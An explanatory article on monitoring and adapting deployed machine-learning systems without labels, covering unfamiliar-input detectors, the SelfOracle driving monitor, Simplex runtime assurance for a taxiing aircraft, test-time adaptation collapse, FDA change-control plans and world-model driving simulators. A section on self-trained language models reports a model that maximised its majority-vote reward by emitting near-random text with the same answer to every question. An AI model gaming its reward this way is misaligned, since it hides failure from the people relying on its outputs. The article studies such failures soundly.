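If a minimum distance τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the method amounts to accepting an input if it lies within τ of some training example and flagging it otherwise. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. Nearest-neighbour detectors in factories work in a similar way, so the theorem explains when they can be trusted.

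Whether the minimum distance exists depends on how one measures distance. Measured in pixels, an image of an empty street is closer to one of the same street with a distant pedestrian than to one of the empty street an hour later in different light. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a suitably trained network may separate the two kinds of input better. This requires the network to retain the information that distinguishes them, and training without labels may not make it do so.

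### Exactly when a monitor must be blind

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that a monitor trained without labels must fail under certain conditions, which they call label blindness. The conditions are strict:

- The input has two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂.
- The training objective depends only on x₁, and the distinction that matters for safety depends only on x₂.
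- Training produces a fully compressed representation z, which keeps everything the objective needs and nothing else.

The proof uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b and is zero when the two are independent. Training minimises I(x; z) − βI(z; y₁), where y₁ is the training target and β sets the balance between compressing x and predicting y₁. Keeping any information about x₂ in the representation z would raise the first term without improving the second, so the best representation has I(x₂; z) = 0. Any unfamiliarity score computed from that representation therefore detects a change in x₂ no better than chance.

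Choosing the training data carefully does not help. Because x₁ and x₂ are independent, training only on images with certain values of x₂ gives the model no information about x₁ and creates no pressure to represent x₂.

Lao's example of the flipped road signs nearly meets these conditions. If the training video contained only left-turn signs, a monitor built on that encoder could not flag the first right-turn sign.

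Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly. The third condition is an assumption about how networks train, and real networks may keep information they do not need. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to extend their argument to cases where z contains a little information about the label. With four equally likely classes, a guess based on no information is wrong at least 75 percent of the time. If z contains just 0.1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the class, the minimum error rate falls to about 58 percent. The guaranteed error is therefore much lower under near-independence than under complete independence, and experiments are needed to measure how badly a monitor performs.

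The team removed a random quarter of the classes from a dataset, trained on the rest, and tested whether a monitor could recognise the missing classes as unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues call this adjacent detection because the familiar and unfamiliar images are very similar. For example, the same face may have a familiar expression in one image and an unfamiliar one in another. The scores below are the percentage of cases in which the monitor ranks an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one, so random guessing would score about 50.

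| Monitor | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, distance from training data | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation prediction, distance from training data | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion model, repainting error | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, best variant for cars and dishes | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

The monitors trained only on unlabelled images mostly did little better than guessing. CLIPN, which builds on CLIP, also learned from captions, which supply much of the information that labels would. It did well on cars and dishes because the captions often name them, but poorly on facial expressions, for which the captions are less useful.

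The classifier trained with labels was also too unreliable to use as a safety monitor. When one kind of error (missed unfamiliar images or false alarms) was held to 5 percent, the other was between 81 and 89 percent.

Unlabelled monitors can still be useful in several cases despite the theorem. In the team's own tests, SimCLR did well when the unfamiliar images came from a very different dataset. An unlabelled monitor can also work if its objective happens to depend on the features that matter, or if missing the distinction does no harm. For example, a detector meant to find any disease need not tell a new disease from a known one. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a few labels to avoid complete independence, though nobody yet knows how many would be enough.

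They doubt that developers can rule out adjacent cases in advance. A collection of Second World War aircraft could be complete, but a collection of diseases recorded today, however large, can't include those that appear later. Roads pose the same problem as diseases because new vehicles and signs keep appearing on familiar streets.

### SelfOracle and the simulated crashes

The strongest evidence for such monitors comes from conditions that change the whole image. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) describe SelfOracle, a monitor for networks that steer a car from camera images. They tested it on three such networks in a driving simulator from Udacity, an online education company.

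SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. It works as follows:

1. The autoencoder trains on images from normal driving. These came from ten laps in sunny conditions on each of three tracks.
2. The software measures the rebuilding error of each image, which is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixel values.
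3. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share ε of the curve lies above it.
4. While the car drives, the software averages the error over the last few images and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold. The averaging prevents one odd image from triggering the fallback.

For the test, the researchers added rain, snow, fog and changes between day and night, singly and in combination. The networks drove 72 simulations of two laps each, and the simulator recorded every crash and every time the car left the road. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as correct if it came in a window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table shows the results for a variational autoencoder,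 one of the two best versions.

| | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and road departures predicted | 77% | 56% |
| False alarm rate, changed conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| False alarm rate, normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of alarms that were correct, changed conditions | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1 percent in normal conditions alongside the 77 percent, but the results show a rate of 4.6 percent at the setting that produces the 77 percent. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so 4.6 percent means about 55 false alarms an hour. The stricter setting would reduce that to two or three, but the monitor would miss nearly half the crashes.

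SelfOracle did clearly better than the researchers' version of DeepRoad, an earlier method, which predicted 33 percent of the crashes with a similar false alarm rate. SelfOracle's performance depends heavily on the threshold, however. One version, which predicted each image from the preceding ones, separated dangerous windows from safe ones about as well as the variational autoencoder over all possible thresholds. With the threshold set from normal driving, it predicted only 10 percent of the crashes, because the threshold was so high that it never produced a false alarm in normal conditions.

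Stocco and colleagues report that predictions stayed fairly good up to six seconds before a crash. At the simulator's top speed of 30 miles an hour, a car would travel 80 metres in that time, which would usually be enough to stop. But they advise caution about this figure. The simulator made the weather worse gradually, so unusual images appeared long before most crashes, whereas a child running into the road would give no such warning.

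The false alarms in bad weather also show that SelfOracle measures how unusual an image is, rather than how well the car is driving. It raised 1,027 of them at the first setting, compared with 405 correct alarms, mostly because the images were unusual but the car stayed on the road. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) states the main criticism, that SelfOracle uses no information from inside the driving network. The two share only their training images. SelfOracle could therefore miss an error on a familiar-looking bend, or stop a car that was driving well in snow. The study compares it with methods that use this internal information, including a later monitor, ThirdEye, and measures of the network's uncertainty. These methods address the criticism, but they need access to the network, which a supplier may not grant.

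Rain, snow, fog and darkness all change most of the pixels, so the experiment provides little evidence about smaller changes, such as one unfamiliar sign. The researchers ran the monitor on recorded images and did not build a fallback. If a perfect fallback had followed every correct alarm, 23 percent of the crashes would have remained, about a fourfold reduction. That is worthwhile for a research prototype but far from the failure rates that safety-critical systems require.

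### The Simplex pattern on a runway

Engineers get stronger guarantees by monitoring both whether the vehicle's input is familiar and whether the vehicle is about to break a safety requirement. They often use the Simplex pattern, which combines a learned controller for normal operation, a monitor, a verified fallback, and a rule for switching between the controller and the fallback. The controller can contain unknown errors as long as the other three parts prevent them from causing harm.

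*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applies the pattern to a taxiing aircraft. Cofer's employer, Collins Aerospace, built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform with support from DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the aircraft steers by this estimate. The aircraft must stay on the runway or taxiway and avoid unnecessary stops.

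Aviation software must do what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers usually show this by tracing each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace a neural network's weights this way. Cofer's approach accepts that the network may have unintended behavior and tries to keep that behavior from affecting the aircraft's safety.

Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline independently of the network, using conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. The preferred monitor adds up velocity readings from GPS. Another finds the centreline in camera images by detecting edges and patterns, and takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate. The last monitor adds up accelerations from inertial sensors and takes over when the other two are unavailable. It can't be used for long, because a constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration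 grows to an error of half a metre in position after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager uses that monitor's estimate to choose a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. The manager takes into account both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked.

An example with made-up numbers shows why SLOW is useful. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 10 m/s, is pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline and can brake at 1 m/s². It travels 50 metres before stopping and drifts 2.6 metres sideways, so the manager has to command HALT while at least 2.6 metres of pavement remain on that side, plus a margin for the monitor's error. At 5 m/s, it stops in 12.5 metres and drifts only 0.7 metres. Slowing down therefore reduces the sideways room needed and gives the network and the monitors time to improve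 their estimates.

The demonstration includes a monitor that checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, but its role is limited to helping decide whether the aircraft may resume normal taxiing after a SLOW or HALT command. If it wrongly rates an image as familiar, the three position monitors are still there to stop the aircraft from leaving the pavement.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained two versions of the network on images from only part of the day. One learned from morning images and then had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and the other learned from afternoon images and ran at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides give no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the arrangement can work, but not how reliably.

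The mathematical guarantee also covers only the selector and the contingency manager, which the team generated from formal specifications and proved to behave as specified. The proof does not show that the GPS reading is right, that the runway database is current or that the brakes will work. If a monitor reports an error margin of one metre when the actual error is three, the verified software will follow its specification and still carry out the wrong decision. Using different sensors makes it less likely that the network and its monitors will fail together, but mud on the camera could affect both the network and the camera-based monitor.

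Cofer also questions whether engineers can always find a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because position is easy to define and the fallback is to stop. A stopped aircraft may block a runway that others need, but it is usually safe if it stops on the pavement, and the crew or the developers then have time to find out what happened.

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of HALT. In the project's next phase, a network had to choose manoeuvres to avoid other aircraft, and the fallback had to be a complete avoidance function. It had to choose a safe path while both aircraft were moving, and take over while such a path still existed. The stated goal was to keep the required separation under certain assumptions about how other traffic behaves, so another pilot who does something unexpected could put the aircraft outside the guarantee.

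Cofer lists the decision to abandon a take-off as another challenge. Early in the take-off run, braking is a safe fallback. Once the aircraft is too fast to stop on the remaining runway, braking could cause an accident, and it is usually safer to continue the take-off.

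## Models that keep adapting after deployment

Stopping is a poor response to unfamiliar conditions that last. A car can't stay parked all winter, and a hospital that buys a new scanner will use it for years. Researchers have therefore built models that use unlabelled data to adjust to new conditions during operation, an approach they call test-time adaptation.

A method that adapts a deployed model without labels can only optimize a quantity computed from the inputs or the model's own outputs. The best-known methods increase the model's confidence or the consistency of its predictions. Accuracy often rises too at first, but confidence and consistency can keep rising after accuracy has started to fall.

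### How Tent adjusts a classifier

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, describe a method for classifiers that have already learned from labelled data. It lowers the entropy of the classifier's predictions,

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets the same. The team chose it because low-entropy predictions on corrupted images were right more often, and because heavier corruption raised the entropy.

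Tent repeats these steps for each batch of images:

1. As the images pass through the network, each normalisation layer centres and rescales its values using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. An ordinary network would use averages stored during training.
2. The layer multiplies each value by a scale γ and adds a shift β.
3. Once the network has made its predictions, the software computes their entropy and moves γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers it: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β, where η sets the size of the step. (A diagram in the paper prints plus signs, which would raise the entropy.)
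4. The next batch passes through the network with the new γ and β.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1 percent of the network's parameters. The rest stay fixed, because changing every parameter could take the network too far from what it learned in training.

Tent substantially reduced errors on corrupted photographs. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five severities. Tent's error on it was 44.0 percent, compared with 50.2 percent for a network trained to withstand noise. On CIFAR-10 photographs with the most severe corruption, the error was 40.8 percent without adaptation, 17.3 percent with new normalisation statistics alone and 14.3 percent with Tent. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore came from step 1, which starts afresh with every batch. Errors can accumulate only in step 3, because it is the only step that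 carries changes forward. Wang and colleagues also report that Tent can adapt a model trained on street scenes from a video game to photographs of real streets.

Tent did worse when the model was already wrong on most inputs. A classifier trained on handwritten digits had an error of 71.3 percent on photographs of house numbers, and Tent raised it to 79.8 percent. A method that also used the labelled training data reduced the error from 71.3 percent to 38.7 percent.

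### Why confidence can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a classifier labels images of a crossing as either "clear" or "pedestrian". In fog, it gives one image a 60 percent probability of "clear". The entropy of this prediction is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If the probability rises to 99 percent, the entropy falls to 0.06 nats. It falls by the same amount whether or not the crossing is clear, because the formula does not include the true answer.

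The direction of the step is easiest to see with the log-odds of "clear", z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when the model leans towards "clear" and negative when it leans towards "pedestrian". The derivative of the entropy is

dH/dz = −p(1 − p)z,

so a step that lowers the entropy makes a positive z larger and a negative z more negative. Each prediction moves further towards the class it already favours.

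Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single prediction has this trivial solution. They rely on the batch to prevent it, because its images share γ and β and the software can't optimise each prediction separately. But a batch also has a trivial solution, which is to give every image the same class.

For example, suppose a batch has ten images. The model gives six of them a 60 percent probability of "clear" and the other four a 60 percent probability of "pedestrian". To keep the example simple, the software can only add one number, b, to the log-odds of "clear" for all ten. Each step changes b in proportion to the average of p(1 − p)z, where z is the resulting log-odds of "clear" and p is the corresponding probability. At the start, each of the six images contributes +0.097 and each of the four contributes −0.097, so b rises from zero. As it rises, the log-odds of the four move closer to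 zero and their contribution weakens. Once b passes 0.41, the model favours "clear" for the four as well, and they start to push b up.

| b | "Clear", the six images | "Clear", the four images | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 52% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 0.04 |

In the last row, the model reports a clear crossing in all ten images with at least 99 percent confidence. If the four images did show pedestrians, it now misses every one. Its entropy is almost as low as possible, and a model that was correctly certain about all ten images would score no better. Tent adjusts many scales and shifts instead of a single number, so it can also find good solutions, and on short tests it usually does. But the entropy still doesn't show whether the model has found a good solution or collapsed.

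This is worse in driving because images arrive in order. A car's camera may record only clear road for an hour on an empty motorway, and each batch would push b further towards "clear" before the car reaches a town. A monitor that tracks the network's uncertainty, one of the alternatives to SelfOracle, would show the network becoming more certain. Anyone who can influence the incoming images could also influence the updates, as with poisoned training data.

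### Seven and a half million images

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such methods remain useful over long periods. It defines collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same model without adaptation. Earlier work had shown that Tent collapses on a sequence of 15 corruptions, but some newer methods appeared stable on that sequence. *RDumb* introduced a benchmark ten times as long, with 7.5 million images per run. One corruption fades out as another fades in, as when fog turns to rain, while the difficulty stays constant. The table shows average accuracy for a standard network, ResNet-50, at three levels of difficulty.

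| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Like Tent, ETA lowers entropy, but it skips images whose predictions are very uncertain or resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving the parameters far from their original values. RDumb is essentially ETA with a reset to the original parameters every 1,000 batches. At medium difficulty, that reset raised accuracy from 1.1 to 38.9 percent.

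Of the seven existing methods that train the model during use, six collapsed on at least two levels of difficulty. EATA was the exception on this network, but on a vision transformer it scored 38.5 percent, below both the unadapted model (42.0 percent) and RDumb (50.2 percent). RDumb beat EATA on seven of nine architectures and was within half a point of it on the other two. Recomputing the normalisation statistics without any training never caused a collapse in the ResNet-50 tests.

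ETA's results show how a short test can mislead. On the earlier benchmark, ETA scored 43.8 percent, against 18.0 percent without adaptation, and showed no sign of collapse. A developer who stopped testing there might well have released it. Even the longer benchmark is short compared with a product's time in use, since a camera at 30 frames a second would record its 7.5 million images in less than three days.

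Resetting also has drawbacks. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, because the model has to adapt again from the start. The right interval also varies, and Press and colleagues used a separate set of corruptions to help choose theirs. A thousand batches of 64 images amount to about 36 minutes of video, so a vehicle whose model went wrong early in the cycle could drive for half an hour before the next reset. The 2026 paper reports the same long-run decline in newer methods and with changes other than image corruption, such as a switch from photographs to other styles of picture. It proposes a different remedy, which reportedly performs about as well as RDumb without an interval to tune.

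Researchers have also tried to make each update less likely to do harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes SAR, which looks for parameter values around which the entropy changes little, so that a bad update has less effect. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) covers another approach, AETTA, which estimates accuracy without labels by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the predictions disagree. Counting disagreements alone would miss a fully collapsed model, because such a model gives the same answer whichever parts are off.

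Software could also track how often the model predicts each class, but a pedestrian detector that has output "clear" for an hour may have collapsed or may be on an empty motorway. Running the adapted model on stored images with known answers would be a more reliable check. This requires labels, but far fewer than training does.

### Language models that vote on their own answers

Language models can collapse in the same way. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try several outputs and shift towards those that earn a reward. For mathematics, developers normally need to know the correct answers to assign rewards. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the model's own majority vote instead. The model produced 64 answers to each question, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

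Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model for mathematics, trained on test questions without their answers. Its score rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for school students, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. It also improved on questions from other tests. After training, its single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote, probably because the votes it trained on improved as the model did. However, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

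Majority voting works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. But a model might give the right answer 30 percent of the time, the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. That wrong answer would then win a vote among 64 answers about four times in five, and training would make it more common. A larger vote would make the problem worse, and with 1,000 answers the wrong one would win almost every time.

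The expected reward for an answer is the majority answer's share of the votes. It rises from 0.4 to 1 as the model's answers become unanimous, whether the majority is right or wrong. The reward is highest when the model is completely certain, which is also when Tent's entropy is lowest.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of training for longer on larger sets of problems. At its peak, their model's accuracy on other mathematics tests had roughly doubled. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched the accuracy achieved by training with correct answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy reached about 75 percent of that level after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with correct answers kept improving the model.

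The reward jumped to its maximum just as accuracy collapsed. When the researchers read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. On an easier training set, the collapse came later, after more than two passes through the data.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the 30 AIME problems and saw no drop in accuracy. They suspect that with so few questions, the model soon settles on an answer to each one, so every attempt earns the same reward and the model has nothing more to learn from. With a large supply of new questions, training keeps rewarding agreement between attempts until giving the same answer to every question becomes the easiest way to agree. A deployed car or medical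 device is in this second situation because it keeps receiving new data.

The team tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Holding back 1 percent of DAPO with its correct answers (about 174 problems) was enough to find a good stopping point. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the tests.
- **Taking labels from a frozen model.** The original model voted once on every question, and training then used those fixed labels. This was much more stable and performed about as well.
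- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse considerably. The model's own votes were sufficient to pick out these problems.

Researchers still disagree about how much to trust the votes. *TTVS* (2026), which builds on Zuo and colleagues' method, keeps majority voting and describes it as a robust signal. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority can reflect a systematic error, especially on complex problems. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the majority is strong and otherwise uses the votes mainly to rule answers out. This helps when the model is unsure but not when it is confidently wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when the votes are reliable.

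*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by using an outside tool to check answers before they count. The paper shows one case in which a popular wrong answer gains votes with every round of training, and another in which the check corrects it. Like lidar in depth estimation, the tool provides a result that doesn't depend on the model's predictions. Arithmetic is easy to check this way, but checking whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour is much harder and may require a biopsy.

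### Approving changes in advance

A developer can use unlabelled data from operation to adapt a copy of the model while the deployed version stays frozen. Engineers test the copy on labelled cases, release it if it passes, and keep the old version so that they can return to it. This is the National Academies committee's "outer loop", with test-time adaptation as one way to train the copy. It is slower than adapting the deployed model directly, but if the test detects that a copy has collapsed, that copy never reaches a patient or passenger.

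The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires manufacturers to resubmit a medical device for review when they make a significant change to it, which discourages frequent updates. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, later changes that follow it need no new submission.

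FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of its December 2024 guidance of the same title. In it, FDA asks for a three-part plan, which the table illustrates with a made-up product that checks X-rays for pneumonia.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and the performance they should reach | Retrain the model for two new types of scanner |
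| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | Find at least 95 percent of pneumonia cases on each type of scanner |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Retraining could reduce accuracy on old scanners, so test those too |

The 2024 text defines test data as data never used in the algorithm's training. These data should represent the patients the device is meant for and generally come from different sites than the training data. Such data would help expose a shortcut like the one in the COVID-19 classifier. According to Healthcare Dive, the planned changes should be specific, and the manufacturer should be able to verify and validate them. A promise to keep improving the model with new data would probably be too vague. Manufacturers should also state whether an update will be the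 same on every device or vary between clinics.

The guidance is not binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation. However, the statute allows FDA to require performance standards for changes made under a plan, as well as notification if the device does not work as intended.

The 2024 guidance explicitly includes devices whose software changes the model automatically, and StarFish Medical, an engineering firm, describes the 2025 version as having the same scope. But Tent would be hard to fit into a plan because it changes the model after every batch and uses the new version on the next one, which leaves no time for a test. A device that adapted a copy of its model overnight and installed it only if it passed an automatic test would fit much better. The plan could then omit human approval of each release, but it would still need labelled data and pass marks for the test.

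Automatic tests become less reliable as more updates go through them. Suppose an update has to get 3,000 labelled cases right, which by the rule of three puts its error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. A model with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing. If a device produced a hundred such updates, about five would pass, even if each was tested on new cases. Reusing the same cases saves labelling, but then the device gradually selects updates that happen to suit those cases. Old cases would expose a model that classifies every image as healthy, but somebody has to label images from a new scanner to find out whether the model has adapted to it correctly.

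Returning to the old version limits the harm only if somebody notices the problem. A reset on a fixed schedule, as in RDumb, does not depend on anyone noticing, but it discards good updates along with bad ones. The old version may also perform poorly by then, because the update was a response to changed conditions. A plan therefore needs to include a fallback, such as having radiologists read images from the new scanner without the software.

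Other regulators may be stricter, and European aviation's proposed rules exclude online learning altogether. FDA is considering whether newer models need a different approach, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper raises the possibility of continuous adjustment after deployment. It also suggests that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own, which would matter if a supplier updated that model without telling them. The paper sets no policy, and FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

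## Driverless cars trained on unannotated driving data

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, evaluates each new version of its software before release, much as the FDA expects manufacturers to do when they change a medical device under a plan. Its cars record far more driving than anyone could label. Developers use such recordings to train driving models and to build the simulators used to test them.

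### Why developers want to learn from recordings

An hour of video from one camera at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames. If somebody took a minute to mark the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in each frame, labelling that hour would take 1,800 hours, or about a working year. Annotators can label some frames and let software label the rest, but a fleet with several cameras on each car still produces far more video than they can label.

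Labels also fix in advance what a model can learn. If the list of categories includes "lorry" but nothing for a plank sticking out of one, the annotator draws a box around the lorry, and the plank is missing from the training target. A model trained to predict the next second of video has to predict where the plank will be, because the plank will be in those frames too.

The third reason is that the recordings capture rare events. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week and at that scale regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. Something that happens once in a million miles will turn up in the recordings several times a week, even if nobody thought to list it.

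Wayve, a British developer, put this argument into practice in 2023 with GAIA-1. This is a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop and how it will respond to the car's own actions. According to Hu, one of its developers, the training is self-supervised. Software turns the recordings into a sequence of discrete codes, called tokens, and the model learns to predict each token from the earlier ones. Training lowers

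−Σₜ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁),

where zₜ is the token at position t. Hu reports that performance improves with scale, as it does in language models. The hope is that a model can't predict traffic well without learning how vehicles move and how drivers react to each other.

A distant pedestrian still contributes very little to the average loss. Predicting further ahead should help, because a pedestrian who steps into the road changes what the surrounding cars do next.

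### What takes the place of the annotator

Video prediction is only one way to train on unannotated driving data. In the others, people's judgement enters at different points.

| Training | What the model learns from | Whose judgement it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Video prediction | The next part of the recording | Whoever chose the drives |
| Imitation | What the human driver did | The driver |
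| Automatic labelling | The output of another model | Whoever built that model |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | A reward for how the drive went | Whoever wrote the reward |

A model that learns by imitation needs no annotator, but it still has a target, the recorded steering and braking of the human driver. Suppose a box lies in the road, and half of the recorded drivers steer 10 degrees left while the other half steer 10 degrees right. A model trained to minimise the squared difference between its steering angle and the drivers' does best by steering straight at the box. Its average loss is then 100, compared with 200 if it always steers left. Developers can avoid this by having the model output several possible paths, with a probability for each.

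Recordings of good drivers also contain few examples of how to steer back from the edge of the lane, because good drivers rarely drift there. When a model learns by imitating these recordings, a small error can put the car in a position where the model's next output is worse.

In automatic labelling, a model labels the data instead of a human annotator. This model can work slowly and use later frames, so it can label a blur 80 metres away as a cyclist if the car recorded the cyclist clearly when it drove past. The new model is then trained to reproduce these labels, including any systematic mistakes in them.

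In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards as it drives in a simulator. If a collision subtracts as much reward as 1,000 metres of progress adds, any manoeuvre that gains 10 metres with less than a 1 percent risk of collision increases the model's reward on average. Whoever chose the 1,000-metre figure therefore decided how much risk the car should take, even though nobody labelled the data.

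Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Foundation Model whose components exchange learned lists of numbers, so that training can adjust them all together. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in a form that other software can check. Waymo uses these outputs to validate decisions while the car drives, to run simulations and to provide feedback for reinforcement learning. Categories such as "school bus" must come from annotators or an automatic labeller, so Waymo's cars do not learn entirely without labels.

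Wayve's GAIA models are a purer example of training on unannotated driving data, but they generate video for simulation and testing. The model that steers the company's cars may be trained differently.

### Testing by driving in a simulator

Engineers can't write a requirement for each number that passes between a network's layers, so they test the car's behavior. Replaying a recorded drive is not enough, because the recorded traffic can't react if the new software brakes earlier than the original driver did.

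Closed-loop simulation solves this problem. As Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, describes it, the simulator generates sensor readings for the current scene, and the driving software uses them to choose a manoeuvre. The simulator then moves the car accordingly, works out how other road users respond, and generates new readings. Errors can therefore build up as they would on a road.

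Simulation can also supply situations that are too rare or dangerous to test with real cars. The expected number of crashes per mile is

Σₛ fₛcₛ,

where fₛ is how often situation s occurs per mile and cₛ is the chance that the car crashes in it. Suppose a car meets a wrong-way driver once in 10 million miles. Observing 10,000 such encounters would take 100 billion miles on the road but perhaps only a few days in a simulator. If the car crashes in 200 of them, wrong-way drivers should cause one crash every 500 million miles.

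Older simulators relied heavily on hand-built scenes, but a world model can generate new ones. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a Wayve model that generates video from several camera views at once for roads in Britain, the United States and Germany. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters and learned from about ten times as much data, according to EVMagz. Wayve built GAIA-3 to evaluate driving systems because real hazards are rare and unsafe to reproduce (James, 2025, *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that generates lidar readings as well as camera images. One example starts from a real event and continues with a generated encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way.

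### When the simulator learned from the same roads

A learned simulator can share the blind spots of the software it tests. A company that has recorded 20 million miles can expect two wrong-way drivers in its data, but there is a 14 percent chance that it has none. In that case, both the simulator and the driving model would lack examples, and the simulator would have to extrapolate such a driver's behavior from other driving.

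Its guess about how other drivers react affects the result. In the example above, the car crashed in 2 percent of the simulated encounters. If real wrong-way drivers are less likely to swerve than simulated ones and the true figure is 10 percent, there will be a crash every 100 million miles instead of every 500 million. The simulated videos could look realistic even if the crash rate is wrong.

A simulator can also get common situations wrong. For example, most of the recordings it is trained on may come from a cautious car that leaves large gaps, so other drivers rarely have to brake hard for it. Those recordings contain little evidence of what happens when a less cautious car cuts in. If the simulated drivers always make room, less cautious driving software will look safe.

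GAIA-2 illustrates another possible link between the simulator and the driving model. It can take some of its instructions as lists of numbers from a driving model. If that model doesn't represent a feature, its numbers can't specify that feature for the simulator to draw.

Waymo responds that its simulator draws on more than the company's own recordings. The simulator is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that older simulators are limited by collected on-road data, while the new one can simulate situations the fleet never encountered. Waymo also claims in its announcement that this provides a more rigorous safety benchmark.

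A world model can generate scenes missing from the driving data, but that doesn't ensure that road users in those scenes react realistically. A simulator that can depict a wrong-way car may still not predict whether its driver will swerve. To check such reactions, developers need evidence from outside the simulator, such as crash reports or manoeuvres that they stage on a track and then repeat in simulation. Waymo has used reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. People chose the roads and events from real crashes, so the test didn't depend on a world model to generate them.

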